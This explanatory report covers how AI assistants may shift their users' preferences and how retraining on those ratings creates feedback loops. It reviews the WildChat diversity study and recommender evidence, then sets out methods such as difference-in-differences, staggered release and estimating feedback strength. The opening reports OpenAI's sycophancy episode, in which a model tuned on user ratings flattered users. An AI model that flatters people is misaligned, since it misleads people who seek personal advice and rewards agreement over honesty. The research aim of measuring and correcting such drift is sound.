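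People do seem to have changed how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that they had started to ask it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. It says AI and society had "co-evolved", which leaves open how much of the change its own product caused. A bias towards agreement can do more harm when people ask for personal advice, so a rating signal may become more dangerous without becoming more biased.

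OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Both measures use a standard other than users' latest ratings. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it could recognize sycophancy as a fault without checking whether users liked it.

### The WildChat study

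Qiu and colleagues supplemented their mathematical model and simulation of lock-in by looking for signs of feedback in real conversations. They used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models, collected through a separate website over 12 months. If new versions of a model learn from people whom earlier versions have influenced, the ideas in users' messages might become less varied. Qiu and colleagues tested whether variety fell over time, and whether its trend turned downward when a new version replaced an old one.

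They first used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. A clustering program then arranged these concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups closer to the root. The main measure, called lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are. Write |T| for the size of the whole tree and |G| for the size of the smallest group that contains both concepts. The formula is then

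D = 1 − log E[|T| / |G|] / log |T|,

where E is the average over all pairs. If no two concepts have anything in common except the whole tree, |G| equals |T| and D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, |G| is 1 and D is 0. A score of 0.5 means that the concepts typically fit into a group of about 2,300, which is the square root of 5.4 million.

The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which Qiu and colleagues call value-laden. They also excluded 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from software that used the website as a free service.

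Qiu and colleagues had data for three model updates, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. At each update, they used a regression kink design to test for a sudden change in the slope of the diversity trend. The reasoning is that most outside influences change smoothly, so they shouldn't bend the trend on the exact day the website switched versions. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates, and each change was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

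The result was less consistent for the second GPT-3.5-turbo update. Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different selections of conversations and definitions of diversity, for a total of six measures. Only two showed a significant downward turn at this update, and one pointed upward (p = 0.06).

They also tested whether messages from the same person became less varied after each update, using the most active 1% of users and accounting for the date, the language, the person's stage of use and other factors. Comparing each person's messages over time reduces the risk that the results merely reflect a new version attracting different people. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short (p = 0.07). Those two came from measures that Qiu and colleagues consider secondary because they ignore how closely related different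 topics are. Since all six estimates draw on the same users' messages, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Over the year, value-laden diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The rise among GPT-3.5 users is evidence against the simple account that AI use steadily narrows what people talk about. The trend could still have bent downward at the updates, with diversity rising more slowly afterward.

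Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialized work from one model to the other, but note that this would not explain the difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of AI's versatility, which would increase diversity and could hide the effect of feedback.

They describe their findings as early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell after the updates. Their method assumes that nothing else changed the trend at the same time, and they acknowledge that data collected over time often contain such influences. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained later versions on these conversations, but for the study it is enough if WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

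Even a sudden change at an update wouldn't show that training on human data caused it. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse others or reply in a different style, and people may change their requests in response. This could happen even if the developer had trained the new version entirely on old human data. To isolate the feedback loop, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in how recent their human data are.

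The study also measures what people write about, not which answers they prefer. Less varied messages would change the mix of comparisons that a company collects, but those comparisons might still reflect the same preferences. WildChat may therefore show AI's influence on its users, but it does not measure AI-induced drift in preference data.

### Field evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems on platforms such as YouTube raise a similar concern about feedback, but studies of their effects on real users have produced mixed results. Qiu and colleagues cite randomized experiments and observational studies that found echo chambers, as well as opposing findings, including a 2022 study by Brown and colleagues of YouTube's recommendations to real users. They cite a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues as evidence for both sides, and report that systematic reviews have not reached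 a definite conclusion.

A recommender can narrow what a person sees by responding to their viewing history, even when the underlying model stays the same. Clear evidence of echo chambers would therefore not show that retraining causes them. To measure the effect of retraining, researchers would need to compare users of a continually retrained system with users of a frozen version.

The findings may also not apply to chat assistants. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders adapt to each person, while most assistants learn from everyone's preferences together. A recommender might therefore confine people to separate echo chambers, while an assistant might draw all its users into one. Researchers who measure only whether users drift apart would miss the second effect, and could even mistake it for a healthy decline in polarization.

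## Collecting data that can separate AI-caused change from other change

A company can't use ordinary preference data to work out afterward how users of a retrained assistant differ from users of a frozen one, because a time stamp shows when a rater made a judgment but not what had influenced the rater. To separate preference changes caused by AI from other changes, the company has to record more about its raters or decide in advance who gets which model and when.

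Standard drift-detection software can't separate AI-caused change from other change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated a classifier that changed its own future data, and tested two common drift detectors on it. One monitored the incoming data and usually detected the changes, but it would have reacted the same way to changes with an outside cause. The other checked for a rise in the model's errors and detected nothing, because feedback can make a model's predictions more accurate. A reward model that gradually shifted people's preferences toward what it rewards could likewise seem to improve with every new batch of ratings.

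### Exposure records and repeated comparisons

An exposure record should cover which assistants a rater uses, how often, since when and for what. A yes-or-no question about AI use is too crude, partly because the assistants change. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warm, relationship-seeking behavior increased by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, so someone who used AI daily in 2023 had different exposure from someone who started in 2025. You also can't tell from a product's name what a rater uses it for. A third of the British adults in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

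The company also needs to show raters the same set of comparisons, word for word, in every wave of data collection. Because the answers stay the same, policy shift can't explain a change in the ratings. The question, the instructions and the rating scale must stay the same too. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the chatbot each participant had been using. The researchers considered these different questions and left the first survey's responses out of one of their main analyses.

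Pairs that split raters evenly are the most useful for measuring drift. A 0.41 increase in the reward difference between two answers raises the share of raters who prefer the first from 50% to 60%, but from 95% to only 96.6%. Sampling error is smaller at 95%, but the shift relative to that error is still nearly three times as large for the evenly split pair. Pairs where people strongly prefer one answer can make sense for other purposes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on such pairs because raters were more consistent about them.

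### A difference-in-differences example

Suppose a company has two groups of raters, one that uses its assistant and one that has no access to it, and shows both groups the same comparisons in January and July. The table shows how often each group chooses a particular answer style.

| Raters | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Unexposed | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

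The unexposed raters' change gives an estimate of outside drift, which is 4 points. Subtracting it from the exposed raters' change leaves the part due to the AI:

(62 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 8 points.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Its result is less precise than a single share because it combines the sampling errors of all four shares. With 1,000 independent comparisons for each share, the standard error is 3.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take nearly 10,000 comparisons for each share.

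The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the AI had not influenced anyone. If the groups start at different levels, the company has to decide whether to measure that amount in percentage points or on the reward scale of the Bradley-Terry model. A rise from 50% to 54% is 4 percentage points, or 0.16 on the reward scale. For a group that starts at 80%, a rise of 0.16 on that scale is 2.4 percentage points.

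Self-selection breaks the assumption if the people who choose to use the assistant were already changing faster. For example, they may also have started reading on their phones, and their share would have risen by 9 points without the assistant. The AI would then have caused only 3 of their 12 points, but the calculation would still give 8.

People who choose AI differ from those who don't. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, those who wanted to talk to AI about an emotional experience already thought it less judgmental than a person and better at giving advice, while those who wanted to talk to a human thought humans gave better advice. After the conversation, only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. An estimate based on voluntary users may therefore be wrong for people whose employer requires them to use an assistant.

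Earlier waves of data provide a partial check on the assumption. If the two groups' preferences changed in similar ways for a year before the assistant's release, they would more plausibly have continued to do so without it. Researchers used this kind of check after Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI blocked access there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. It cautions that differences between the countries' users could still bias the results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant differences in trends before the ban, though such a test can miss small ones. Both studies measured programmers' work rather than their preferences, but a company could apply the same design to a fixed set of comparisons.

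The ban also shows that people without official access may still be exposed. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians' use of Tor, a network that can hide a user's location, increased, and concluded that programmers' output recovered quickly because they had found ways around the block. In the worked example, suppose 30% of the supposedly unexposed raters secretly use the assistant and are affected as much as other users. The AI's true effect is then 8/0.7, or about 11.4 points, and outside drift is only 0.6 points.

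A similar error occurs when users pass the AI's influence on to people who don't use it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's effects on the people in its data, such as an app's existing users, from its effects on the wider population of potential users. If AI-written emails and articles caused 3 of the 4 points of change in the unexposed group, outside drift was only 1 point and the AI changed its users by 11.

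The calculation can also overstate the AI's effect. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, existing users fulfill the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. If outside drift was 6 points but non-users were irritated by AI writing and moved back by 2, non-users would show a rise of 4 points. The calculation would then attribute 8 points to the AI, when its true effect on users was 6.

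### Random and staggered release

A company can prevent self-selection by choosing at random who gets a new model first. It might release the model to half of its users in January and to the rest in July. The two halves are alike on average, so the half still waiting shows how preferences would have changed without the new model. If the new model caused a difference between them, the second half should begin to change in the same way after July.

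Week-long A/B tests like Meta's are too short to measure a change in preferences. To do that, a company would have to keep the groups apart for months and show both groups the same fixed comparisons in addition to answers from each group's own model.

Randomly assigning individuals to different AI versions doesn't stop them from influencing each other. For example, two colleagues using different versions may read each other's AI-written reports. Assigning whole workplaces or towns reduces this problem but requires more participants, because people in the same place tend to change together.

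Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain why a record of a model's predictions and their outcomes isn't enough to detect feedback. The model makes different predictions for different people, so their outcomes might have differed anyway. They propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome has probability α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, the number of cases needed per group at the usual 5% significance level is about

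N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

If the company randomly assigns people to the assistant or to no AI and their final shares are 62% and 54%, this calculation gives 292 comparisons per group. With that many, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. For the conventional 80% chance of detection, the company needs about 600 per group. It would need about 19,000 per group to detect a difference between 54% and 55% even half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability". Their method also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If the assistant made half its users like short answers more and the other half like them less, the average might not change.

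Another design repeatedly switches which assistant each group gets. For example, one group could get short answers for two months while another gets long ones, and then they swap. If each group's preferences repeatedly follow the style it is getting, an outside cause is unlikely. Gower-Winter and colleagues used this principle to build a detector that assigns predictions to different regions of the data, swaps them at fixed intervals, and tests whether the data shift with them.

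In their simulations, the detector usually ignored outside drift and gave false alarms in 0–20% of runs without feedback. Longer intervals helped it detect weak feedback, but it became much less reliable when sudden outside changes happened more often than the swaps. They tested it only on synthetic data and on real datasets with feedback added, so its performance on human preferences is unknown.

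They also found that detection has to happen before the feedback loop settles. This also applies to difference-in-differences. Suppose the assistant raised its users' share by 8 points before the first wave, and the effect has stayed the same size since. Both groups would then rise by 4 points between January and July, and the estimated effect would be zero, even though the assistant still accounted for 8 points of its users' share. To detect that effect, the company would have to change the assistant or withdraw it from some users.

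### Estimating feedback strength from three models

Hardt shows how to estimate feedback strength, b, from the models a company has already trained. Under the rule that the next model equals s + b × the current one, the stable signal s cancels when one model is subtracted from the next. For three successive models m₁, m₂ and m₃,

b = (m₃ − m₂) / (m₂ − m₁), and s = m₂ − b × m₁.

In the earlier flattery example, the weights on flattery were 0, 0.50 and 0.85. These give estimates of 0.35/0.50, or 0.7, for b and 0.50 for s, which match the values used in the example. The company could then calculate the limit of 1.67 without waiting for retraining to reach it. If training includes a penalty p on large scores, the company must multiply both estimates by 1 + p. If b differs between traits, the company must estimate it separately for each one.

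The method fails when s also changes. Subtracting one model from the next then gives

m₃ − m₂ = b × (m₂ − m₁) + change in s.

Suppose there is no feedback, but people's taste for an answer style grows steadily for outside reasons, so that successive models give that style weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The formula gives a b of 1, which would mean feedback so strong that retraining never settles. Outside drift can also hide feedback. If a scandal reduces the stable signal for flattery from 0.5 to 0.2 after the first retraining, the weights are 0, 0.50 and 0.55, and the estimate of b is 0.1 when the true value is 0.7. Hardt notes that b can no longer be identified from successive models unless there are restrictions on how s and b change.

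Sampling error is another problem. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the difference between two successive weights has a standard error of about 0.1. In the flattery example, the weight increases by only 0.17 from round 3 to round 4 and 0.12 from round 4 to round 5, so the ratio of those increases is almost meaningless. The estimate is most reliable in the first few rounds, while the model is still changing quickly.

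Unexposed raters can supply the missing information. If their judgments show that s fell by 0.3, the company can add 0.3 to the second increase of 0.05. The corrected increase is 0.35, which again gives b = 0.7. This works only if outside events affect both groups equally. Difference-in-differences requires the same assumption.

A randomized release avoids the need for unexposed raters. Suppose one group gets a model with a flattery weight of 0.9 and another gets one with a weight of 0.5. If models trained separately on each group's later ratings have flattery weights of 1.13 and 0.85, then b is 0.28/0.4, or 0.7. Any change in s affects both groups and cancels out. The estimate will be too low if the company collects the ratings before people have had time to respond to the models.

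This work is still needed when a model performs well on new data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyzes data that mixes a response to the deployed model with outside drift. It proves that retraining can track a moving target, the stable model at each moment, if feedback is weak enough. The total error depends on how far the target moves. A larger share of outside data makes the feedback loop more stable, although the outside data may itself change quickly. Because the target already includes the effect of feedback, a company can track it closely without learning how much of it the AI caused.

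### Judgments that users make and judgments they delegate

Some records of choices no longer come from people. A shopping agent may choose a product for its user, or a coding agent may accept another model's edit. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analyze what happens when a recommender retrains on a mixture of users' own choices and choices made by the previous model. They define the delegation share as

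delegated choices / (users' own choices + delegated choices).

They measure concentration as the probability that two randomly drawn choices are the same. They prove that concentration increases over repeated retraining, and conclude that long-run diversity depends on the share of choices that users make themselves. Rare options are likely to disappear first, because they may be missing from one batch by chance, and the next model will then suggest them less often.

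The increase may be small if users keep making new choices. Suppose users like ten options equally, so two choices match 10% of the time. If each batch contains 100 choices by users and 900 by a model that draws options in proportion to their predicted popularity, the probability of a match rises to about 10.5%. It stays near 10.5% even if the model makes 9,900 choices instead of 900. With only 10 choices by users and 990 by the model, it rises to about 14%. Under these assumptions, the number of choices users make matters more than their share of the batch.

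The share of judgments that come from agents matters much more if agents always choose the most popular option. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, and half of all judgments come from agents that always pick the majority's favorite. Then 80% of recorded judgments will favor short answers, however much data the company collects. In an ordinary preference dataset, this would look like a large rise in the popularity of short answers, even though no user had changed their mind.

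The company can avoid this error by recording whether the user or the agent made each choice and training only on the users' choices. But users probably delegate decisions they care less about, so the remaining choices may not represent their preferences as a whole. The company could ask a random sample of users to choose for themselves before seeing the agent's choice. This would also help with users who formally make a decision but accept whatever the agent suggests.

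### When few people are unexposed

A comparison group without any AI exposure is becoming harder to find. If only 5% of applicants qualify, the company has to screen 20,000 people to recruit 1,000. A large exposed group can't make up for a small unexposed one. With 100 comparisons from unexposed raters in each wave, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is at least 7 points, however large the exposed group is. The few people who still avoid AI may also be unusual, and their preferences may follow different trends.

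Paying some users to stop using the AI for a few weeks would create a comparison group, but their preferences might not return to what they were before they used it. If their preferences didn't change during the break, the company couldn't tell whether the AI had never influenced them or whether its influence had lasted.

A more practical approach is to let everyone use AI and randomly vary its style, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. Completion rates were high, at 89% for the four-week trial and 87% for the single conversation and its follow-up a month later. Researchers can then measure how a warm assistant changes people compared with a cold one, but not how either changes them compared with having no AI. The first comparison is often sufficient for a developer choosing between two versions.

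A company could also keep a small random group of users on an older version for a year. This would show the combined effect of all the updates released that year, but not any influence the older version already had. It would deny those users improvements, and some might leave. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their own method deliberately gives some cases the wrong prediction, which can be unethical or impractical. Varying the length of answers is easier to justify than withholding a correction to medical advice.

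Baseline data are cheap to collect, but only before a release. If a company asks users to judge a fixed set of comparisons before it adds a feature such as long-term memory, it will have a record of their earlier preferences. It still needs a comparison group to know how those preferences would have changed without the feature.

### Using the estimate

In the worked example, the company could train its next assistant on the exposed raters' current share of 62%, or on the 54% estimated for the same people without the AI's influence. The differences in reward between the two styles are 0.49 and 0.16, respectively. With the illustrative τ of 0.1, an assistant that used both styles equally often before training would use the preferred one 99% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second.

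The estimate doesn't determine which share the company should use, because that depends on whose preferences should count. The company can gather more evidence by showing users their earlier choices and asking why their choices changed.

The company also shouldn't treat 54% as exact. Even if the assumption about the two groups is correct, with 1,000 comparisons for each share, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 59%. The company could train versions of the model on several values in this range and check whether they behave differently enough to matter. If they do, it needs more data before it can justify a precise correction.

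A correction should also apply only to the traits the company has measured. If feedback is strong for flattery and weak for accuracy, the company can use unexposed raters for flattery or penalize it directly, and keep learning about accuracy from all its users. After releasing the corrected assistant, the company has to measure the effect again, because this version will influence people differently from the one it measured before.
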